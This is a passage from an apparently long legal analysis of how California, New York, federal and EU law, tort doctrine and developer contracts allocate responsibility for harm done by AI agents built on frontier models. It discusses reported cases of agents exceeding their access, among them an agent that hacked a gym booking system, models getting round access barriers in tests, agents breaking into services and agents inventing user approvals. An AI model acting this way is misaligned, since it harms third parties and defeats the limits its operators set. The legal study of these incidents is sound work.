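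SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests its models against them, uses outside evaluators, decides on release and responds to incidents. The law doesn't prescribe specific tests or thresholds. The developer must follow its published framework, but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, but it didn't require the company to keep that pledge.

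When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

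Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to inform a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries that result from theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On the published facts, neither the Medicare portal nor Anthropic's visa applications clearly qualifies.

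SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Agents are likely to cause a lot of harm that falls far below these thresholds. If agents built on one model wrongly cancelled a million bookings worth $50 each, people would lose $50 million, but the loss would not count as catastrophic under SB 53. The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it. A developer could use that exclusion to blame the scaffold, though the argument would not be very convincing if the model itself found and exploited a flaw.

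California's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law on most points, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the published framework. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, which is less time than California allows. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

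Agent builders can read what developers publish under these laws, but they have no right to anything more. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from its public report and doesn't have to send builders the full version. Developers send incident reports to the state rather than to builders. A builder in California may therefore have a weaker claim to information about a Californian model than a builder in the EU does.

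Illinois has a separate measure on frontier developers, SB 315. Developers shouldn't assume that complying with California's law is enough there.

### The federal position

The United States has no federal statute specifically for developers of highly capable models. CNA explained in September 2026 that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in its tests unless there is also a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or a rule for its industry.

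General laws cover some of these duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak, though probably not when the information is a place on a gym's waiting list. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, for example by concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. This may be the most useful federal rule for agent builders. It gives a developer a reason to make sure that anything it publishes about its monitoring is true, though it doesn't require the developer to publish anything.

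The promises in the White House accord of September 2026 are not law, and no court can enforce them directly. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Besides the monitoring and internal checks that the six companies agreed to, it provides for an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes a voluntary testing regime called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is apparently the same agreement.

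How much the external auditor achieves will depend on who chooses it, what it can see and whether anyone outside the company reads its findings. If a signatory publicly claimed to have passed an audit that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could probably treat the claim as deceptive. A company that simply stopped taking part would be harder to pursue.

Congress was considering stronger rules in the autumn. CNA mentions a bill that would make companies report a model's attempts to evade human oversight. At the Senate hearing that LaCasse covered, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked lawmakers to require disclosure of incident logs to third parties, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked for independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Two senators also planned a bill on penalties and liability for hacking by AI agents. Hobbhahn's proposal would probably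 help builders most, since an evaluator present throughout development could find problems before anyone builds on the model.

### The duties compared

The table leaves out the accord because it is not law. The Code of Practice isn't law either, but it has a column because developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Duty | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
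|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Models with systemic risk, including adversarial tests | Realistic scaffolds and tools; outside evaluators in most cases | As the developer's own framework provides | As in California |
| Document, for builders | Annex XII, and a good understanding of capabilities and limitations | Answers to further requests, normally within 14 days | Nothing beyond what is public | Nothing beyond what is public |
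| Document, for the public or a regulator | Test results to the AI Office on request | A risk report to the AI Office before release | A published framework, and a report with each new model | A published framework |
| Restrict | Reduce systemic risks; the Commission can order limits or withdrawal | No release unless the developer judges the risks acceptable | As the developer's own framework provides | As in California |
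| Report incidents | To the AI Office, without undue delay | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The fitness class under these laws

Andrew Bird's agent acted in Melbourne in April 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules for models and before New York's law took effect. In a hypothetical version, the same thing happens in Lyon in January 2027, and the agent's Claude model is above both compute thresholds.

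Anthropic would have had to test the model for systemic risks. Anthropic has signed the Code, and OpenClaw was already well known, so the tests should have included a scaffold like OpenClaw. But Anthropic would have tested for severe hacking and loss of control, because nothing in the Act or the Code requires a developer to check whether its model respects a waiting list. Anthropic still has good reason to check, since a model that fails to respect a waiting list may well cause trouble elsewhere.

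Bird would have had no right to Anthropic's documentation. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, and Article 53(1)(b) entitles only providers of AI systems to the documentation. Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, might qualify, although a scaffold that lets the user choose the model may not count as an AI system until someone connects a model to it. Anyone who did get the documentation would learn from the Annex XII items how to connect the model, but not necessarily that the model might cancel a stranger's booking.

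No law in the table would have required Anthropic to restrict the model because of what happened, or to report it. Losing first place on a waiting list is not serious harm to health or property, and it falls far short of a catastrophic risk under California's law. A lawyer could argue that the agent interfered with personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right, and that infringing such a right counts as a serious incident, but the argument is weak for one altered booking. The gym would be more likely to have a duty, because European data-protection law requires organisations to record breaches that affect the personal data they hold.

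The answer changes more if a company runs the agent. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a booking agent built on Claude. The firm is a provider of an AI system, so it can demand enough information to understand the model's limitations well, ask under the Code whether the model has altered other people's records, and complain to the AI Office if Anthropic doesn't answer. If the agent cancels a patient's operation and the patient's health suffers seriously, Anthropic would have 15 days under the Code to report the incident to the AI Office once it knew that Claude was involved. Article 55 would not require Anthropic to tell the hospital or the other firms whose agents run on the same model.

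## Can a developer be made to pay for harm done through another firm's agent?

A report to the AI Office would not compensate the patient in Lyon whose operation an agent cancelled. She would have to sue. She couldn't sue the agent, because software is not a legal entity, as the Australian lawyer Hayden Delaney said of the gym case in Fakti's *AI Out of Control*. The possible defendants are the firm that sold the agent, the hospital whose system let it cancel the operation, and Anthropic, which trained the model.

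Courts in Europe and the United States could in principle order a developer to pay for harm done through another firm's agent, but none appears to have done so by December 2026. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law has essential gaps, especially for model developers.

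### Duty, and the losses that don't count

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan. The plaintiff has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly, and that the carelessness caused her a harm the law recognises.

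People generally owe strangers reasonable care to avoid foreseeable physical injury, but the duty is much narrower for financial loss and distress. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Under existing negligence law, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the developer owed her no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Much of the harm agents have caused so far, such as through altered bookings and unauthorised purchases, involves the same kind of loss.

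He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. Deleting a stranger's reservation through a security flaw could qualify. This would be a sensible extension of the law, but judges would have to make it.

Courts also limit the duty for ordinary sales. A car dealer, for example, doesn't have to check whether customers have a driving licence, although some will drive badly. A developer could argue that selling access to a general-purpose model is much the same. That argument is weaker for a restricted hacking function, because the developer already vets applicants and knows why it needs to. Ramakrishnan says negligence can cover carelessly entrusting someone with a dangerous model, even if the model works exactly as intended.

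### What a system card proves

A developer will find it hard to argue that a hazard was unforeseeable if its own system card describes it. If an agent built on GPT-6 Astra injures someone while getting round an access barrier, the injured person can show the jury OpenAI's finding that the model tried to get round such barriers in 19% of test runs.

She would still need to prove a breach. Foreseeing a risk is not careless in itself, so a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have done more about it. In the earlier example of 400 firms, a $600,000 repair would have prevented $1.6 million of harm. A developer that knew both figures and left the model alone would have trouble defending its decision. Ramakrishnan points out that in car design cases, courts look at the maker's policies, its release decisions and the overall accident rate. They could do the same here, so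 the jury wouldn't need to trace the error through the model's parameters.

A developer's safety tests can also help its defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending case over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI cited "thorough safety testing" in its written answer of November 2025 and said that the model had passed. A published warning also makes it easier to blame a builder that ignored it.

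A developer is in a much worse position if it privately recorded a hazard and told nobody. The record proves actual knowledge and can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when conduct is outrageous, including when it shows reckless indifference to other people's rights. Ramakrishnan worries that liability therefore discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. Car and chemical makers have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to run tests. The AI Act and SB 53 put some of the same pressure on the largest AI developers.

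### When another firm's act comes in between

The plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness, not just its model, caused the harm, meaning that the accident probably would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims. Even if a developer should have run more tests, it is hard to prove that they would have found the fault or that the developer would have fixed it.

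Test results can sometimes show how likely it is that a missing precaution caused the harm. If a model causes harm at rate *r* without the precaution and at rate *s* with it, the precaution would have prevented a share (*r* − *s*)/*r* of the accidents. Civil courts normally require a probability above one half. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, a policy on when the model should ask the user cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. If the same proportions held in real use, which is a large assumption, there would be an 81% chance that leaving out the policy caused an unauthorised purchase by Sol. For Astra the chance would be 37%, which is too low under the ordinary rule, so a claim over a missing safeguard can be harder to win when the model is safer.

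Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that judges often relax the ordinary rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In cases about missing warnings, many courts presume that the person would have heeded one. A court could likewise presume that a builder would have added an approval step if the developer had recommended it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that a jury may infer that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

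The developer's next defence is that somebody else's act broke the causal chain, which lawyers call a superseding cause. A later act generally doesn't free the first wrongdoer from liability if the risk of that act is what made the first conduct careless. Builders often leave out an approval step, so the developer should expect that mistake and would normally share the liability. The developer has a better defence if it told the builder never to give the agent administrator credentials and the builder did so anyway, although a court may still reduce the developer's share of liability rather than remove it.

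A deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation more often. If a thief spends weeks defeating strong safeguards and then robs a bank's customers, the developer will probably not be liable. But if the developer had sold an advanced hacking model with no safeguards, it could not use the thief's crime as a defense, because crime was the obvious danger. The law is uncertain between these cases. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a congressional panel that listed deliberate misuse by users among the situations that existing law doesn't clearly resolve.

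When several defendants are at fault, a jury usually assigns each a percentage. Suppose the harm is $1 million and the jury puts 30% on the developer, 60% on the builder and 10% on the deployer. If the builder is bankrupt and each defendant pays only its own share, the victim gets $400,000. Some states make defendants jointly and severally liable, so she could collect the whole million from the developer, which would then have to recover what it could from the others. This makes large developers attractive defendants even when a small builder was mostly to blame.

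### Is a model a product?

Product liability may spare the plaintiff some of this work, but American courts haven't settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2023 a California judge refused to treat social media platforms as products, but in 2025 a Missouri appeals court treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as one.

If a court treats a model as a product, a plaintiff can claim that its design was defective. In many states she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. For an agent, the alternative could be a model trained to ask before it changes anyone else's records. A rival model that behaved better would be good evidence that the alternative was practical. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

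OpenAI's policy on asking the user complicates such a claim, because either OpenAI or the builder could have told the model to ask. If OpenAI had published wording for that instruction and the builder had left it out, the omission would look like a fault in the builder's design. OpenAI hasn't published the wording, which weakens its position.

A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning about risks that the maker knew about or should have foreseen. Ramakrishnan therefore considers both claims quite close to negligence in practice, even though product liability has a reputation for being strict. He also doubts that product liability could replace negligence, because it doesn't cover stolen models or agents that a developer runs internally.

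### Component makers and informed buyers

Most model developers supply only one part of the finished agent. American law's rule for component suppliers appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A supplier is liable if either the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

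A model that deletes strangers' records in many different scaffolds looks defective itself. If it does so only when a builder gives it administrator credentials and tells it never to stop, the defect is more likely in the builder's design, and the developer would be liable only if it had helped substantially with that design. Sending engineers to set up the customer's agent might well count as substantial help, but publishing the format for tool requests hardly would.

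Two asbestos cases show when a supplier must warn people other than its own customer. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a company had supplied crocidolite, a particularly dangerous kind of asbestos, to the manufacturer Johns-Manville, whose pipes later exposed a warehouse worker to it. California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave the warning to its buyer if it meets two conditions. It must have warned the buyer adequately, or know that the buyer is or should be aware of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on.

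The supplier lost because the evidence didn't show that the buyer, Johns-Manville, knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other asbestos. A developer could lose for the same reason. Every builder knows that agents make mistakes, but few could know without being told that a particular model tends to cancel other people's bookings. Annex XII documentation wouldn't help the developer much if it left that tendency out.

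*Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) concerned companies that sold the US Navy turbines and other equipment without the asbestos insulation needed to run them. The Navy added the insulation, and sailors became ill. The US Supreme Court held that a maker must warn if its product requires another part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

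A model needs a scaffold before it can act as an agent, so a developer that advertises its model for agent work seems to meet the first condition. The developer could reply that the same model works well as a chatbot. *DeVries* is also binding only in maritime law, and state courts can choose a narrower rule. It is still useful to plaintiffs because the court rejected the excuse that the dangerous part came from somebody else.

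### Agents that nobody assembled in advance

The reasoning in both asbestos cases depends on the combination existing before anyone uses it. With OpenClaw, the user picks the model, adds skills written by strangers and may change them daily. The agent can also start subordinate agents, as The Indian Express notes. Nobody designs the resulting combination in the ordinary sense, so it is hard to say who integrated the components or which informed buyer should have passed on the warning.

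Agents from several firms may also end up working together without anyone arranging it. Suppose a booking agent asks another company's payment agent to reserve a hotel and wrongly reports that the customer has approved a non-refundable rate. The payment agent pays. A court would struggle to find one defective component, because the payment agent relied on a statement it could not check and the booking agent never handled any money.

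Srinivasan (2026) suggests that legislators decide in advance how to divide liability in such cases. They could make all the developers jointly and severally liable, divide the cost by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent that directed the others is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would be the easiest for victims to use, provided that logs record which agent directed which. It would also usually make the builder mainly responsible, since the builder gives an agent the means to hire others. A model developer would still be responsible for its model's general tendency to invent approvals.

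### *Garcia* and the claim against Google

The closest thing to a precedent on model suppliers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a chatbot rather than an agent. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. She sued Character Technologies and also Google, alleging that the underlying model came from work done at Google and that Google had helped build it into the app.

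In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product and allowed the component claim against Google to proceed on the allegation that Google had substantially participated in integrating the component into the app. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and nobody had yet proved what Google contributed or whether its contribution made the app defective.

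Nobody will prove it in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the suit and four related ones, as Ramakrishnan records. The ruling binds no other court, but it shows that a model's supplier can have trouble getting out of such a case before it has to hand over evidence, which is often what it most wants to avoid. However, the alleged links between Google and Character Technologies were unusually close. A developer that sells API access to thousands of builders on standard terms has a much better argument that it took no part in the integration.

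*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy. Later plaintiffs will have even more reason to look for a solvent supplier.

### Suits over OpenAI's own agents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was the developer, the builder and the deployer. A plaintiff in such a case can focus on OpenAI's conduct without having to account for another firm's choices. Keith reports that the congressional panel asked whether the company had isolated the training environment properly, monitored the agents and acted quickly once it found out what they were doing.

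Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes another possible case, an attack in May that involved hundreds of packages on RubyGems, a registry of code for programmers to use. Independent researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. If the link is right, a claim would again be for negligence, since a company that runs a model internally hasn't sold anyone a product.

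Florida and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit legal group, each sued OpenAI in 2026. Kovacs reported on 30 September that the company was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Neither Florida's suit nor LASST's appears to have produced a ruling on liability by December, so their claims are still allegations.

If plaintiffs won a case about OpenAI's own agents, the ruling would do little to settle whether a booking company's mistake breaks the causal chain. It could still matter to builders' customers. If a court held that a reasonable developer watches for certain behaviour in its own agents, later plaintiffs would ask why the developer had sold other firms a model with the same behaviour without warning them.

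### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness.

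Software can also be a component. If a defective model makes an agent defective, and the agent's manufacturer built the model in or authorised its use, the victim can claim against both companies. Each is liable for the full amount and can then try to recover part of it from the other. Neither company can use a contract to take away the victim's claim.

The developer has several defences. It is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished agent or to instructions from the agent's manufacturer. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. A developer that hosts its model gets little help from the defence normally available to a maker who shows that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The developer is still responsible for defects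 due to updates, or a lack of safety updates, within its control.

The Directive also helps victims with evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume one if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty may need to show only that a defect was likely. These rules would make it much harder for a developer to avoid liability by pointing to the complexity of its model.

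Under these rules, individuals can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A business can't claim, and neither can someone who has only lost money. The patient in Lyon could recover if the cancelled operation made her health worse. Someone whose flight an agent cancelled would need another legal basis. That usually means proving fault under national law, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

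The Directive takes effect through national law, which each member state had until 9 December 2026 to adopt. If a state is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a victim can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company. People harmed by the same agent in two countries could therefore have different rights in 2027.

### AB 316 and the two federal bills

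Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still dispute foreseeability and causation or blame another defendant. Anthropic could therefore argue that Andrew Bird set up his agent badly, but not that nobody is responsible because Claude acted on its own.

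Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Neither had become law by December, and both will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

| | AB 316 | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act |
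|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Removes one defence | Creates a federal right to sue over AI products | Extends federal hacking law to agents |
| Developer's knowledge | As in ordinary law | For a missing warning, it knew of the risk or should have foreseen it; irrelevant to the strict-liability claim | It knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Harm covered | As in ordinary law | Includes financial, reputational and emotional harm | Damage or loss from hacking |
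| Who runs the agent | Can't use the defence either | Liable mainly for substantial modification or intentional misuse | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage |
| Criminal liability | No | No | Yes |

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would fill the gap that Ramakrishnan identified, because it covers financial harm. It also defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in it, so a developer couldn't argue that a hacking ability wasn't part of the design because nobody had intended it. A plaintiff could sometimes ask a jury to infer a defect from the accident alone. A developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken every possible care.

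The bill deals less well with agents that one firm builds on another's model. It counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, which includes both Anthropic and the booking company, but it doesn't specify how they should share the cost. A company that only runs the agent can usually get out of the case if a solvent developer is also being sued. That would concentrate claims on the firms with the most control over the model, and could make companies that run agents less careful about permissions. The bill would also void unreasonable contractual limits on liability.

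Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, as MeriTalk describes it, an agent's developer is civilly and criminally liable if it "knew, or had reason to know" that the agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Because having reason to know is enough, a developer couldn't protect itself by not testing. OpenAI has already rated Astra's hacking ability as Critical, so it could hardly dispute that it knew. A case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

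Liability depends largely on who counts as the developer of an agent. Hawley speaks of companies that develop and train agents, and according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he proposes to prosecute companies that know what their agents can do and don't create reasonable safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't develop the booking company's agent. If the definition covers only the company that builds the agent, that company could be liable for a hacking ability that only the model's developer could have measured. If it includes everyone who contributed code, the author of a free scaffold could face prosecution. Congress should name the model's developer explicitly and ask each company about the safeguards it controls.

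Keith's panel warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer simply because an agent broke the law. "Had reason to know" is a familiar standard for awarding compensation, but it is a low standard for criminal liability, which could send an executive to prison.

### Should liability be strict?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn compares it with the law on dangerous animals. In many places, the owner of a tiger must compensate anyone it hurts, however good the cage was.

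Victims would benefit most, because they wouldn't have to find out what happened inside a company that holds nearly all the evidence. Developers would also have to consider the total harm from a release, including harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent, and might release fewer risky models. Hawley argued at a Senate hearing that every other manufacturer already has to pay when a faulty product hurts people (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). That is a good argument for treating AI companies like other manufacturers, but not for anything stricter, because other manufacturers pay only when the product is faulty.

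A rule that made developers liable for every misuse of their models would be hard to defend. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals cryptocurrency. Few people would make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught well. Strict liability would also make a developer pay for the harm its model does without crediting it for benefits to people who aren't its customers. A model that finds flaws in free software protects millions of such people, but a developer that expected to pay for every attack might remove that ability for everyone, including defenders.

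Bankruptcy creates a less obvious problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has assets of $10 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $60 million precaution would halve the chance. Society gains $500 million from it on average. Under strict liability, though, the developer can never pay more than its $10 billion:

- Without the precaution, it expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.
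- With the precaution, it expects to pay 0.5% of $10 billion plus the $60 million, or $110 million.

The developer saves money by skipping the precaution under strict liability. A negligence rule changes this, because a developer that takes the precaution owes no compensation. It would therefore spend $60 million on the precaution to avoid $100 million in liability. This assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care, but it weakens the claim that stricter liability always makes companies more careful.

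Compulsory insurance could help. Keith's panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of large accidents. Insurers would struggle to set a price because they have very little history to work from.

Strict liability could also hurt builders. Kahn mentions that it might curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a booking company's mistakes may prefer to sell its own booking agent, whose permissions it can control. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects more broadly that the AI LEAD Act would divert effort from keeping America's lead in AI. That drawback is real but hard to weigh, because the article doesn't estimate it or compare it with the harm the Act would prevent.

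A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes strict liability for whoever runs the model. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would pay for any harm Kimi caused. The rule is simple and still works when a model's developer is beyond the courts' reach. But it gives odd results for agents. Anthropic would pay for an accident if the agent's builder used Anthropic's API, while a cloud reseller would pay for the same accident if the builder accessed the same model through the reseller.

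Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks special problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and that these problems call for refining the law rather than overhauling it. Agents built on another firm's model are often both complex and beneficial to third parties.

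One such refinement is Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. If a model did something clearly wrong that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could use its test records to rebut this, so it would have a reason to keep good ones. This rule seems better than general strict liability, but an agent's fault may lie in the model, the scaffold or an add-on. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know who had caused it. The court required everyone who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. Courts could ask the same of the developer and the builder, since they hold logs that the victim lacks.

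### The fitness class, under three assumptions

Nobody has shown what Anthropic knew before April 2026 about how Claude behaves on badly protected booking sites. Suppose that the gym case had happened in California and that one of the following was true:

1. Anthropic tested carefully and found no tendency to alter strangers' bookings.
2. It found the tendency and told nobody.
3. It published the finding and advised users to require approval for every cancellation.

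The member who lost first place on the waiting list would probably get nothing in any of them. He wasn't injured, nothing he owned was damaged, and negligence law rarely protects an expectation of getting into a class. Private suits under the federal hacking law generally require at least $5,000 of losses or some more serious harm. AB 316 would prevent Anthropic from blaming Claude's autonomy, but it wouldn't give him a new claim.

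What Anthropic knew would matter more if the harm were greater, for example if the same agent had cancelled a stranger's hospital appointment and she had become seriously ill as a result.

| Claim against Anthropic | Careful tests found nothing | Found it, told nobody | Found it and disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably fails, because there was no breach | Strong, with a risk of punitive damages | Depends on whether Anthropic should also have repaired the model |
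| Failure to warn | Fails, because the risk was unknown | Strong | Weak, if the warning reached the person setting up the agent |
| Strict liability under the AI LEAD Act | Possible, if the model was defective | Strong | Possible, because a warning doesn't cure every defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, if it covers model developers | Possible, if Anthropic knew that the model could hack | Strong, unless other safeguards were reasonable | Depends on the safeguards, since disclosure alone may not count as one |

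The last row differs from the others because the bill addresses what a model can do. A developer might know that its model can exploit flaws in websites but never have seen it do so without being asked. The developer would then owe reasonable safeguards even under the first assumption.

The agent's apology would do little to settle whether Anthropic is liable. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent telling Bird that it should have been more careful. A jury might find that persuasive, but it is a model's output and hardly an admission by Anthropic.

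Under the third assumption, Anthropic would say that Bird had the warning and ignored it. He would bear some of the blame, and the booking software's supplier probably more, since IBTimes UK attributes the weakness to that software rather than to the AI. But Anthropic couldn't easily use the rule in *Webb*, because Peter Steinberger gave away the scaffold and never bought or resold the model. If Bird had his own Anthropic account, as seems likely, there was no informed buyer between him and the company, and Anthropic would have had to warn him itself.

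## How far can contracts pass responsibility to the firm that builds or runs the agent?

A developer and a builder can agree in advance how to share the cost of a claim. They mostly use liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other, and indemnities, under which one party pays for claims that outsiders bring against the other. Large developers write the standard terms, and a small builder that signs up online has to accept them or find another model.

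### What the standard terms have in common

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all decline to guarantee that their models' output is accurate, according to Reworked, a publication on workplace technology. They also exclude liability for indirect losses and typically limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", with any faults they have.

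This kind of cap is based on the price of the model, not the damage an agent can do, so it weakens the developer's reason to fix a fault. In the earlier example of 400 firms, a $600,000 repair would have prevented $1.6 million of harm. If each firm paid $1,000 a year for the model and could recover no more than that, the developer would owe them at most $400,000 in total. The developer would save money by not making the repair, unless the people harmed could sue it directly.

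Developers do accept one large risk, copyright claims. By January 2024, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were all offering to protect business customers against them, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Customers often have to protect the developer in return. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a Google clause that requires business users to defend and indemnify Google, including for its legal fees.

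### Anthropic's terms, applied to an agent

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, contain no clause specifically about what agents do. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. They must also judge whether the model's output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it before use. This arrangement works well for a firm that reads a draft letter before sending it. But an agent's output may be a request to cancel a booking, which the scaffold carries out at once, so the builder has to decide whether a person should review such requests when it designs the agent.

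Anthropic's indemnity to its customers is much narrower than the one they give Anthropic. It protects paying customers only against intellectual property claims, and it excludes those claims to the extent that they arise from combining Anthropic's service with other companies' technology, which agent builders routinely do. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims, and pay any judgment, when the claims relate to the customer's "inputs" or to a use that broke Anthropic's rules. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to either indemnity, so a builder could owe the full amount of an injured person's claim.

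Anthropic defines "inputs" as whatever the customer or its users submit, and a scaffold submits something at every step. Under a broad reading, the builder would owe the indemnity for almost any accident, even if it had followed every rule. A builder would reply that the clause concerns the submitted material itself, such as stolen personal data. This narrower reading seems better, because the broad one would hardly have required Anthropic to mention broken rules as well. Disputes under these terms go to private arbitration, so there may never be a public ruling on the point.

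The cap on damages between the two companies applies even if the harm was foreseeable and the company at fault had been warned, so a builder can't escape it just by showing that Anthropic knew of a dangerous tendency in its model. The terms and the documents they incorporate make up the whole agreement, so a reassuring sentence in a system card is probably not a contractual promise.

Builders that use beta services have even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exclude these services from indemnity and cap the company's liability for them at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. Anthropic can also designate "Covered Models", whose traffic it may keep and review even if it has promised a customer not to store any data. This access helps Anthropic find misuse, but makes it harder for the company to argue later that it couldn't have known what an agent was doing.

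### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

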